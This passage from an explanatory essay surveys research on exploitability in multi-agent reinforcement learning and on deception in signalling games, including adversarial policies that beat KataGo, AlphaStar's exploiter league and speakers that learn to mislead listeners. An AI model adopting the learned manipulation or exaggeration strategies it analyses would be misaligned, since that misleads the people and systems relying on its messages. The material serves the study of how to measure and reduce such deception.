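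DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had done well at Atari games, served as a comparison. Its policies were highly exploitable because they always chose the move with the highest estimated value, and good poker play has to be unpredictable. Averaging its past policies afterward did not bring it close to equilibrium either, because the DQN agents had played only against each other's latest policies and so had experienced too narrow a range of situations. For averaging to work, it has to influence the agents' training as they learn.

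In the far larger game of two-player limit Texas hold'em, the agent lost to the three best programs from a 2014 competition by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. A player who always folds would lose 750. Those programs relied heavily on poker expertise, while the agent had learned from the cards and bets alone. But narrow losses to three opponents do not measure how much a dedicated adversary could have won, and the game was too large for Heinrich and Silver to report the agent's exploitability.

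### Making the last policy converge

Another group of methods changes the reward so that the last policy converges. Perolat and colleagues penalise each player for moving away from a fixed reference policy. Like friction on a pendulum, the penalty makes policies that would otherwise cycle forever spiral toward a resting point. This point is the equilibrium of the penalised game, which differs slightly from that of the original game. To remove the difference, they solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference, and repeat. They prove that, for two-player zero-sum games and some others, these solutions converge to an equilibrium of the original game. A later version of this method trained DeepNash, an agent that plays the board game Stratego.

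Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied a simpler rule called *magnetic mirror descent*. At each step the new policy π maximises

E[q(a)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ),

where q(a) is the estimated value of action a, ρ is the reference policy or "magnet", and πₜ is the current policy. KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number α sets the strength of the pull toward the magnet, and η sets how far the policy can move in one step.

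In zero-sum games, the distance to the modified equilibrium provably shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per step, where α is the strength of the pull and η is the step size, provided η is small enough. The largest η the proof allows is proportional to α, so halving α brings the endpoint closer to a true equilibrium but takes about four times as many steps. Without the pull, a basic version of the rule cycles or diverges.

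The choice of magnet can matter a great deal for a credulous listener. In the sale game, suppose that the seller always says "good" and that only the buyer is subject to the penalty. The buyer's policy then settles where

odds of buying = (odds of buying under the magnet) × e^(v/α),

where v is the buyer's average payoff from a purchase, here −0.2. With α = 0.1, the last factor is about 0.135. If the magnet buys half the time, the buyer ends up buying 12 percent of the items called good. If the magnet trusts "good" 95 percent of the time, the buyer ends up buying 72 percent of them. So long as it still declines items called bad, the exploitation gain is then 0.43. Training has converged, but the penalty has preserved most of the buyer's credulity.

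Resetting the magnet fixes this. If the buyer who buys 72 percent of the time becomes the new magnet, the buyer in the next solution buys 26 percent of the time, and the buyers in the two after that buy 4.5 percent and less than 1 percent of the time. A company that trained once against a fixed, trusting reference would never reach those later solutions.

*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) uses a magnet that moves on its own, a running average of the network's weights that favors recent versions. The paper compares it with a uniform magnet, which treats all actions equally and so keeps pulling the agent toward actions that are never sensible. In one test, agents had to steer across a grid to choose rock, paper or scissors, and most routes led nowhere. Agents with the moving magnet converged within 2 million steps. With the uniform magnet, agents made no progress for about 7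 million steps under one schedule for reducing the pull, and stayed highly exploitable throughout under another. The averaged network was often less exploitable than the latest one, so averaging can still help when the last policy is already close to equilibrium.

Savcı found that a moving magnet can also lag too far behind and pull an agent back to an exploitable policy. In one comparison, 10 of 40 training runs collapsed when the magnet was a snapshot replaced every 200 updates, while none of 40 collapsed when it was a running average with the same average age. Across all the settings tested, though, the collapse rates for the two kinds of magnet were statistically indistinguishable.

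### A comparison of 7,000 training runs

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Rudolph and colleagues tested an assumption that many researchers had held for years: that ordinary reinforcement learning was unsuited to games with hidden information, and only methods built on game theory would work. They suspected that *policy gradient* methods, which directly adjust a policy's probabilities toward actions that bring higher reward, had done badly in earlier comparisons because nobody had tuned them properly.

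Researchers had struggled to settle such questions because exploitability is hard to compute in large games. They either measured it in tiny games or had programs play each other, and head-to-head results can mislead when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exploitability exactly, in under two minutes, for five games with between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations a player can face. One was a version of Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about dice they can only partly see. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see their opponent's moves.

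They compared seven algorithms. Three were general-purpose policy gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, PPO (a popular algorithm also used to train language models) and a variant of PPO. The others were neural fictitious self-play; the method behind DeepNash; PSRO, a population method; and ESCHER, which is based on minimising regret, a standard approach in computer poker. They tested each algorithm with 50 settings per game, running each setting three times. They then ran the five best settings ten more times each, to guard against choosing one that had just been lucky. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

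The three policy gradient methods generally had the lowest exploitability and performed about equally well. Neural fictitious self-play and the DeepNash method matched or approached them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most of the games and ESCHER in all of them. Direct matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

All three successful methods added a bonus to plain self-play that rewarded the agent for keeping its choices varied, and the bonus started at a higher value than is usual when training a single agent. It acts much like a pull toward choosing every action with equal probability. A company that already trains its agents with PPO may therefore need only a stronger bonus and careful tuning to approach equilibrium in games like these.

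This supports the third premise, within limits. All five games are zero-sum, four of them are similar to one another, and the study tested only one version of each rival method. In preliminary experiments, exploitability was still falling after 10 million steps for every algorithm, so the ranking might change with longer training. An agent with low exploitability in Liar's Dice may also still make false claims, because low exploitability means only that opponents can gain little from the way it makes them.

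## What leagues and populations add

An agent that trains only against itself faces only the tricks it already uses, so it never has to defend against a trick that training hasn't led it to try.

Suppose sellers in the sale game can also say "a mechanic approved this item". The claim is true only of good items, but the buyer cannot check it. Self-play has taught the buyer to ignore the word "good". The seller it trained with never mentioned a mechanic, so the buyer still reacts to that claim as it did before training. If it trusted the claim then, a new seller can sell every item by always making it. The exploitation gain is 0.6, the same as against a buyer who has learned nothing.

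A varied population makes such gaps less likely to last, because different sellers find different claims and the buyer has to handle them all. How much this helps depends on how training selects the opponents and whether they really differ.

### Policy-space response oracles

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a general procedure. An oracle here is a routine that returns a best response.

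1. Start with one policy for each player. Play them against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is a whole policy, and compute a mixture over each player's policies.
3. For each player, use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures. The opponents do not change during this step, so it is an ordinary single-agent learning problem.
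4. Add the new policies to the table, play the missing matches, and go back to step 2.

Several older methods differ only in step 2. Repeated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors, puts all the weight on the opponent's latest policy. Fictitious play puts equal weight on all past policies. *Double oracle* uses an equilibrium of the table, and is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in two-player games if its best responses are exact. In rock-paper-scissors, it starts with rock, adds paper and then scissors, and stops at an equal mixture of all three. This is an example of the worst case, in which it has to add every policy in the game before it finishes.

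The sale game takes two rounds, starting with an honest seller and a credulous buyer. In the first round, the seller's best response is to call every item good, and the buyer has no reason to change. Adding this lying seller gives a table with two sellers and one buyer. All the sellers' weight goes to the liar, so the next buyer added never buys. In any equilibrium of the new table, the buyer never buys and the liar has at least two thirds of the sellers' weight. No new policy does better against this mixture. Because the liar stays in the mixture, a buyer trained against it does not become credulous again, whereas under plain self-play it could.

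An exact equilibrium can give some policies no weight, so new policies get no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy a minimum share of the mixture. They also built a faster version that trains a fixed number of levels of policies in parallel, because the full table grows exponentially with the number of players.

In Leduc hold'em, both versions reduced exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, but then levelled off at a higher value. However, they won more against weak fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that their method may give up some precision to adapt to a range of opponents. This fits with PSRO's poor results in the 7,000-run comparison, which measured only exploitability. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play PSRO needs.

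### Overfitting to a training partner

The same 2017 paper measured how much agents lose when they meet an unfamiliar partner. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents by *independent reinforcement learning*, in which each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings. They repeated each experiment, changing only the random seed, and then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. Their measure of *joint-policy correlation* is

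R = (D − O) / D,

where D is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs from different runs.

In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. On the smallest map, partners from the same run scored 30.44 points between them and partners from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2 percent. On two larger maps, where the agents could see less of what was happening, the losses were 62.5 and 71.7 percent. The parallel version of PSRO cut the three losses to 5.5, 8.2 and 15.0 percent.

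Unfamiliar partners sometimes do little harm. The loss was 0.3 percent in a game about collecting apples and 2.2 percent in one about reaching a destination, presumably because neither game requires the agents to respond closely to each other. Conversation is probably more like Laser Tag, since the right reaction to a message depends on who is sending it. A buyer trained with one seller may have learned little beyond distrusting that seller's habits.

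### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a much larger population. Its players choose among three "races" with different units, and many strategies beat one another in cycles. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained twelve agents for 44 days. The researchers regularly saved frozen copies of the agents and kept them in the league as opponents, so the league grew to almost 900 players.

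The league had three kinds of agent:

- Three *main agents*, one per race, trained to beat everyone.
- Three *main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70 percent of games, or ran out of time, a copy joined the league and the exploiter started over from a network that imitated human players.
- Six *league exploiters* trained against all the saved players, to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

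DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws rather than trying to beat every opponent. An exploiter can therefore be useful even if it has glaring weaknesses.

Main agents played 35 percent of their games against current main agents and 50 percent against saved players from the whole league. The other 15 percent were against past main exploiters and old main players that they could no longer beat. For games against saved players, the league used *prioritised fictitious self-play*. Agent A meets opponent B with probability

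f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]), where f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

and the sum runs over all the candidate opponents C. With p = 2, an opponent that A beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90 percent of the time has a weight of 0.01. A therefore meets the harder opponent 25 times as often. An agent that chose opponents uniformly could ignore a rare but devastating strategy and still have a good average.

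Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in a smaller setup. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from mixing self-play with prioritised opponents, but it forgot more. Its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mixed method.

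The finished AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked human players. But they played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not directly measure how well someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### An exploiter that misleads

A league for the sale game could include exploiter sellers, rewarded for every sale to the current buyer. One of them eventually tries the claim about the mechanic and sells everything. A copy joins the league, and prioritised selection keeps matching it with the buyer, which loses 0.2 per item until it learns to ignore the claim. If the exploiter were one of a hundred equally likely opponents, the buyer would lose only 0.002 per item on average by trusting the claim, and random variation could easily hide a loss that small.

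The buyer's scepticism also depends on who else makes the claim. When honest sellers in the league also mention mechanics, the buyer will learn to distrust the claim only if more than two thirds of the sellers who make it are liars, the same threshold as for the word "good". A buyer that hears the claim almost entirely from exploiters will later turn away honest sellers who make it.

Leagues and populations don't help against a trick that no exploiter finds. In StarCraft, undirected trial and error rarely discovers a strategy that takes thousands of coordinated steps, so Vinyals and colleagues relied heavily on records of human games to train AlphaStar. In their tests, training without human data reached an Elo rating of only 149. Even with this data, AlphaStar's exploiters probably missed weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters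 that train toward specified goals and are much better than AlphaStar's at spotting weaknesses.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested population training in a small zero-sum game with cheap talk. One of two landmarks is the target, and each player tries to get closer to it than the other does. Only the defender knows which landmark is the target, so the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's behavior. Czempin and Gleave trained both players by self-play, then froze one and trained a new opponent to beat it.

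These attacks failed until the players could also send each other any of 50 symbols, which had no other effect on the game. A new defender trained against the frozen aggressor then scored almost twice as much as the self-play defender had. An ideal aggressor would have ignored the symbols, since the defender has no reason to send anything helpful. The symbols may have misled the aggressor about the target, or just confused a network that had not learned to ignore them.

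Training the aggressor against two defenders instead of one largely solved the problem, though the two differed only in their random starting weights. New attackers then did about as well as ordinary opponents, and training against as many as 16 defenders had no clear further benefit. An attacker that trained for twice as long as the aggressor still came out slightly ahead.

Populations helped less in a zero-sum version of Laser Tag. Attackers needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent that had trained against 80 opponents as to beat a self-play agent. But training that population took 81 times as much computing power as self-play, and attackers that kept training eventually won. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents an agent needs may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows. In open-ended conversation, that number could be very large.

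### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

An agent may become hard to exploit just by becoming good enough. Go seems well suited to testing this, because it is a zero-sum game without hidden information and the best programs far surpass human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, which had learned by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze KataGo and trained an attacker against it. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. An early attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick, a new attacker found a different one.

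According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker forms a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo has many chances to save its ring but does not detect the danger. Wang and colleagues found that it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

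This attacker won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above human level. It still won 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet amateur players can beat the attacker, because it plays Go badly apart from this trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

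A league of separately trained Go programs might not have revealed the weakness, because other programs shared it. KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, reported testing several programs around 2020 or 2021 and finding that all of them misjudged such positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was a set of practice games, already added by KataGo's developer, that began from hand-built examples of the attack. The second was nine rounds of training a defender and an attacker in turn. The third was a new program built on a transformer, a different kind of network, in case the original design caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence.

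| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 97% | 4,096 |
| Hand-built examples (May 2024 network) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions. But it won 81 percent when the defender examined fewer positions, after training with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute. It used another version of the surrounding trick, even though the defender had spent nine rounds learning to resist such attacks. To a person, the versions look much alike and are about equally easy to stop.

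These results are evidence against self-play and a simple arms race, but they do not rule out larger leagues. In the nine-round experiment, only 18 percent of the defender's training games were against an attacker, and each attacker developed from the one before. Tseng and colleagues propose PSRO and the DeepNash method as possible remedies, along with defenders that keep learning while attackers train against them. Training against more varied attackers would take a lot of computing power, since finding attacks took 18 times as much as training the defences.

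The May 2024 network is the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. In December 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still used the original KataGo attack as an example of how vulnerable trained agents can be. It also described a less demanding way to find weaknesses, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly and doesn't require training an attacker. Newer versions of KataGo may be harder to fool, but finding out would require new attacks on them.

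### Testing with a fresh opponent

After nine rounds, the defended Go program could beat every earlier attacker in its series, so its record gave little warning of how a new attacker would do. Any league has this limitation. If P is the set of opponents in the league and u(s, π) is what opponent s earns against the agent's policy π, then

max over s in P of u(s, π) ≤ max over all s of u(s, π).

An agent can beat every member of its league and still be far from equilibrium. Its exploitability depends on how well the best possible opponent would do against it, and the league may not include that opponent.

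When a game is too large for an exact calculation, researchers can freeze the agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) call this opponent an *approximate best response* and train it by combining reinforcement learning with search. Its winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win, apart from sampling error.

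Timbers and colleagues first tried the method on agents whose exploitability they could compute exactly. Against agents trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it found 93 percent of the true exploitability in Leduc hold'em and 97 percent in Liar's Dice. In a much larger form of poker, it found only 69 percent against a player who always calls, while a simpler method designed for poker found 99 percent.

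Matches against a strong opponent can be a poor measure of how exploitable an agent is. In Leduc hold'em, a nearly perfect equilibrium player won only 30 percent of what a best response could have won from the trained agent. The agent was slightly more exploitable than one that chose its moves at random.

The same test can estimate how much a speaker could gain by misleading a particular listener. Freeze the listener's policy b, train a new speaker ŝ against it, and compare the speaker's payoff with that of honest policy h:

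U(ŝ, b) − U(h, b) ≤ G(b).

In the opening example, if the new seller never tries the claim about the mechanic, the estimate for the buyer is zero, although the true gain is 0.6. Training several speakers from different starting points makes this miss less likely. Reporting how much training a successful attack took also helps, because a listener that falls for an obvious lie is worse than one that falls only for an elaborate scheme.

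An attack may fail because of the attacker's limits, even when the agent has weaknesses. When Timbers and colleagues tested a chess program, their method beat an early version but found no weakness in later ones. Those versions were far from perfect, and the finished program could not beat the standard chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker lost so consistently at the start that it had no wins to learn from.

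## Experiments in which speaker and listener learn together

The sale game has so few policies that we can follow the learning by hand. Economists and computer scientists have simulated more complex games, in which a speaker and a listener start with no shared code and learn only from their rewards. Several of these games are still small enough that their outcomes can be compared with theory.

Most of the experiments use a game that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. A speaker sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a cheap-talk message to a listener, which then chooses an action. The listener wants the action to match the number, while the speaker wants it to exceed the number by a fixed amount b, the *bias*. In theory, messages become coarser as b grows.

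In the standard version, each player loses the square of the distance between the action and the one it wanted. Suppose the number is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, all equally likely, and b is 0.4. Against a credulous listener, an honest speaker loses 0.4² = 0.16 each time. A speaker that overstates the number by 0.4, capping its report at 1, loses nothing on the four lowest numbers, 0.04 on 0.8 and 0.16 on 1. Its average loss is 0.033, so the exploitation gain is about 0.127.

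If b is below 0.1, the speaker gains nothing by lying, even to this listener. The smallest possible overstatement is 0.2, which would put the action further above the speaker's target than an honest message would put it below.

### Two learners of equal speed

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, gave these six numbers to two simple reinforcement learners. For each number, the speaker keeps an estimate of what each of six messages earns. For each message, the listener keeps an estimate of what each of eleven actions earns. After every round, each player revises the one estimate it has just tested:

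new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate).

A player picks each option with probability proportional to e^(estimate/τ). The *temperature* τ starts at 0.1, so the players try many options that look inferior. It then falls toward zero, until they almost always pick the option with the highest estimate. Neither player remembers past rounds, so neither can punish a lie. Condorelli and Furlan therefore treat the results as a model of a large population of strangers.

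They tried 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5, with 1,000 runs at each. Every run settled, typically within a million rounds, and at most levels of bias the players ended almost exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The exceptions were close to the levels at which the set of equilibria changes, and even there a player could have gained at most about 0.00085 on average by switching to a best response. For comparison, a listener that ignores all messages loses 0.117 per round.

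Messages carried less information as the bias grew. The speaker revealed the exact number only when the bias was close to zero. When the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, the players reached either the equilibrium that is best for both of them or the second best. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium. Lowering the temperature more slowly brought the players closer to the best equilibrium. The broad pattern held when the number of messages, the number of actions and the way losses grow with distance were changed. Results were noisier with nine numbers instead of six, because the players had more estimates to learn.

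This is good evidence for the third premise, that joint training leads to an approximate equilibrium. Neither player knew the rules, yet they reached the outcome that theory predicts. With a bias of 0.4, that outcome is babbling, so the exploitation gain is zero instead of the 0.127 available against a credulous listener. With a smaller bias, the listener still responds to messages, so some profit from lying may remain.

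### A listener that did worse than it should have

In one variation, Condorelli and Furlan made low numbers more likely than high ones. The listener then did worse than it would have by ignoring every message, and the speaker did better than it would have if ignored. They had no convincing explanation, but suggested that several actions might have tied as the listener's best.

Ties cannot explain the listener's loss. All the tied actions earn the listener the same amount, and by the listener's guarantee that amount is at least what it would earn by ignoring the speaker. A listener can fall below this level only if it is not best-responding. If it could still gain ε by switching to a best response, then

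V(s, b) = [max over b′ of V(s, b′)] − ε ≥ V₀ − ε,

where b now stands for the listener's policy and V₀ is what it earns by ignoring messages. A listener can therefore fall short by no more than its own distance from a best response.

So either the shortfall was tiny, like the 0.00085 in the main experiment, or this listener had learned less well than the others. Condorelli and Furlan report that play also stayed near equilibrium in their variations, which makes a tiny shortfall more likely.

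The learning rule makes such errors possible. Each estimate depends mainly on the last twenty or so outcomes, so an unlucky run can make a good action look bad. Once the temperature is near zero, the listener may never try that action again. But such errors could help either player, so they would not by themselves explain why the speaker consistently benefited.

### A listener that corrects at once

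Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, pair a learning speaker with a listener that already knows the speaker's current policy and so has nothing to learn. The listener always chooses the average of the numbers that could have led to the message, weighted by their probabilities. One of their examples is a rental platform such as Airbnb, whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts. The hosts may understand how the algorithm currently behaves, but no single host can influence its training.

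The speaker learns in much the same way as Condorelli and Furlan's, except that it never stops experimenting. Its temperature stays above zero, and it occasionally sends a message at random.

Calvano and colleagues prove that when such experiments are rare but never stop, the speaker has no chance of settling at any equilibrium of the biased game. The theorem applies whenever the bias is more than half the distance between neighboring numbers. With a smaller bias, the conflict is too slight to matter.

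The instability comes from spare messages. In an equilibrium with coarse messages, the speaker may have more messages than it needs. It sends the spare ones only by accident, so they carry no information about the number, and the listener responds to them with 0.5. If b is 0.1 and the number is 0.4, the speaker does best with an action of 0.5, so it learns to send a spare message.

The listener now infers that this message means 0.4, so the speaker also wants to send it when the number is 0.3. Once it does, the listener responds with 0.35. That is too low for the speaker when the number is 0.4, so in that case it switches to a message that brings a higher action. Equilibria in which the speaker uses several messages interchangeably break down too, because learning amplifies any small difference in how the listener interprets them.

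In simulations with 21 numbers and a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the process never stopped. The highest numbers shared one or more stable messages. For lower numbers, the speaker kept moving to messages that had meant something higher, and the listener kept lowering its interpretation of them. Calvano and colleagues compare this to an escalator. A message's meaning moves down until it reaches the lowest number, the speaker stops using the message, and the listener goes back to reading it as 0.5. The speaker then starts using it for a number near the middle.

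Although the code kept changing, it stayed highly informative, and both players earned more than they would have in the best equilibrium. A short calculation shows why their interests coincide here. Let x be the number and y the listener's action. A best-responding listener is right on average, so E(y − x) = 0 and

E[(y − x − b)²] = E[(y − x)²] + b².

The speaker's average loss is always the listener's plus b², so anything that makes messages less informative raises both players' losses by the same amount. The speaker's average loss can't fall below b², which is what it would lose by being completely honest, so it gains nothing in the long run by misleading this listener.

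The speaker keeps exaggerating anyway because, at each update, its learning rule compares messages under the listener's current interpretation, which makes exaggeration look profitable. If the code briefly reveals all 21 numbers exactly and b is 0.1, the exploitation gain is 0.0094 per message. The listener cancels this profit as soon as the speaker acts on it, but then the next exaggeration looks profitable.

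Experimentation can reward exaggeration even when the players want the same thing. Suppose one message in ten is random and the rest are true. A listener who hears "0.10" will choose 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. When the number really is 0.10, both players would do better if the speaker said "0.05", because the listener would then choose 0.095.

In simulations without bias, the speaker achieved between 98 and 99.7 percent of the possible benefit from communication, and it fell short of the full benefit even when it began by revealing every number. Reducing the temperature very slowly nearly always led to full revelation. But when the players' interests conflicted, slowing the reduction eventually lowered the speaker's payoff.

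### Information without an equilibrium

Cycling can keep messages informative even when the players' interests are completely opposed. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum signalling game is uninformative, so someone who studied only equilibria would predict that no information passes. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, argue that one must also study whether and how players reach an equilibrium. They use *replicator dynamics*, a model of a large population in which a policy spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. One of them, Elliott Wagner, had proved in 2012 that populations in a zero-sum signalling game can fail to converge while their messages continue to carry some information.

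In an illustrative guessing game, the speaker sees whether a coin landed heads or tails, the listener guesses, and the speaker wins if the guess is wrong. Some speakers name the true side and others name the opposite. When most speakers lie, listeners who assume the opposite of what they hear do best and become more common. Telling the truth then becomes the better way to mislead, so truthful speakers become more common, and eventually so do listeners who believe them.

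A message is uninformative only when liars and truth-tellers are equally common, which happens only for an instant as the majority changes from one to the other. At most moments one side profits, but neither profits over a full cycle.

### Which side learns faster

Condorelli and Furlan's players settle at an equilibrium, while the speaker in Calvano and colleagues' model never settles. Exploration probably accounts for much of this difference. When the temperature falls to zero, the players stop trying unused messages, so they miss any opportunities that remain. If random messages continue forever, the listener keeps reading spare messages as 0.5, and the speaker keeps finding a use for them.

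The listeners also adapt at different speeds. Condorelli and Furlan's two players revise their estimates at the same rate, so the listener's estimates may be out of date. Calvano and colleagues' listener is always up to date. The games differ in size as well, with 21 numbers in one and six in the other. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the instability theorem also covers a game with six numbers when the bias is above 0.1. Neither paper measures the effect of each difference separately.

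Calvano and colleagues show that their results extend to a listener that has to learn, as long as its learning becomes far faster than the speaker's. They leave open what happens when the listener learns more slowly, but they conjecture that messages would become less informative, because the speaker would respond to habits the listener was already abandoning and would exaggerate too much. The cycles might then grow wider or collapse into babbling.

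A simplified calculation suggests how much a slow listener could lose. Ignore the limits of the range for now, and suppose the listener subtracts from every stated number the amount of exaggeration it last detected. The speaker then exaggerates by a further b and gets exactly the action it wants until the listener catches up. During this time the speaker loses nothing instead of b², and the listener loses b² instead of nothing. If the listener is behind in a share f of all rounds, misleading it is worth

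f × b² per round.

The value of f is 0 if the listener corrects at once and 1 if it never learns, as when a company trains a language model against a fixed partner. A listener that learns can still lose almost as much as one that doesn't if the speaker adapts much faster. The buyer with a long record of honest reports was one such slow learner.

In the real game the numbers go no higher than 1, so after enough rounds of exaggeration the speaker would make the highest possible claim for many different numbers, and the listener could no longer tell those numbers apart. This is one way the collapse that Calvano and colleagues describe could happen.

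A company could shift the balance toward the listener by updating it more often than the speaker or training it on a larger share of the data. The second premise does not specify how fast the listener learns, and a speaker that finds new exaggerations faster than the listener learns still gains from misleading it.

### Communication and manipulation

Earlier machine-learning research on learned communication mostly gave agents a shared goal, and the results for conflicting interests were largely negative. Condorelli and Furlan name one important exception, an experiment that Noukhovitch and colleagues published in 2021. In its game, the speaker's target is a random direction on a circle, and the listener's target is b degrees away from it. Each player's loss is the angle between the listener's action and that player's own target. If the listener has no information, both players lose 90 degrees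 on average. At b = 0 the players' interests are identical, and at b = 180 one player's gain is always the other's loss.

The researchers trained small neural networks at seven levels of bias. For each level, they tried 100 combinations of training settings and looked for the lowest combined loss. That loss rose with the bias, and by 120 degrees the speaker conveyed almost nothing useful. Because these results are the best of 100 attempts, they show that agents with conflicting interests can learn to communicate, but not that they usually will. The networks' policies generally kept changing even after their average losses levelled off.

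A low combined loss can hide exploitation. In one variation, the speaker sent a number on a continuous scale instead of a symbol from a fixed list. In the best run at a bias of 120 degrees, the listener found its own target almost exactly, leaving the speaker about 120 degrees from its target. The combined loss of 120 was much lower than the 180 expected without any information. But the speaker was 30 degrees worse off than if it had revealed nothing, because the listener had learned to extract information from its messages.

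The researchers therefore proposed a stricter test, under which an exchange counts as *communication* only if both players do better than they would without messages. If one player benefits and the other is worse off, the exchange is *manipulation*, and either side can be the manipulator. To choose among training runs, they suggested squaring the two losses before adding them. A run with losses of 60 and 60 then scores better than one with losses of 0 and 120 (7,200 against 14,400), although both pairs add up to 120.

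This test can miss lies. In the sale game, a seller who lies about half of the bad items earns 0.7 from a buyer who trusts the word "good", and the buyer averages 0.1. Both would earn nothing without messages, so their exchange passes the test as communication. By the listener's guarantee, no speaker can fail the test by misleading a best-responding listener. Detecting deception requires comparing the outcome with what an honest speaker would have earned.

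The experiment also led the researchers to question an influential negative result. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had trained pairs of agents to divide a supply of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private value for each item. Self-interested agents learned to share fairly when they could see each other's proposed divisions. But when they could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, they achieved 75 percent of the best possible joint reward, no better than the 77 percent they achieved without messages. Agents rewarded for the total value to both sides achieved 99 percent with symbols and 95 percent without. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge.

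Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the game and found that the agent that moved first took nearly everything, with or without symbols. To check whether the agents found symbols too hard to learn, they let each agent reveal or hide any part of its actual proposal. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, while the first hid everything. The first agent was already winning without communication and would have earned less if its proposals had been visible.

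The researchers then changed the rules so that a deal required one agent to repeat the other's last proposal. Both agents now did badly without messages, and adding symbols improved both their rewards. The original failure may therefore have come from an advantage one agent had without messages, rather than from conflict in general. This explanation is less certain for the original experiment, in which the two agents had taken turns dominating, because the researchers could not reproduce its results even with help from Cao and colleagues.

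The argument about trained partners barely applies to this kind of silence. A listener that has learned to disbelieve false claims still cannot recover a fact the speaker withholds, unless it can infer something from the silence itself. Training both sides may remove the reward for lying but still reward a speaker for keeping its partner uninformed.

### When the incentive fades before the behavior

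Populations can also evolve to hide information. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated robots that searched for food in groups of ten and could flash a blue light. Up to eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away. In each of 500 generations, the best-performing fifth of 1,000 robots became the parents of the next generation, with random mutations to the genes that controlled behavior. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 separate populations.

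The robots flashed at random at first. As they became better at finding food, they crowded around it, so blue light became most intense there and other robots evolved to approach the light. Flashing near food then attracted competitors, so the robots evolved to do it less. The information in the light peaked at generation 16 and fell sharply over the next 30 generations, but it never reached zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of the robots never flashed near food, while 11.2 percent flashed there more than half the time.

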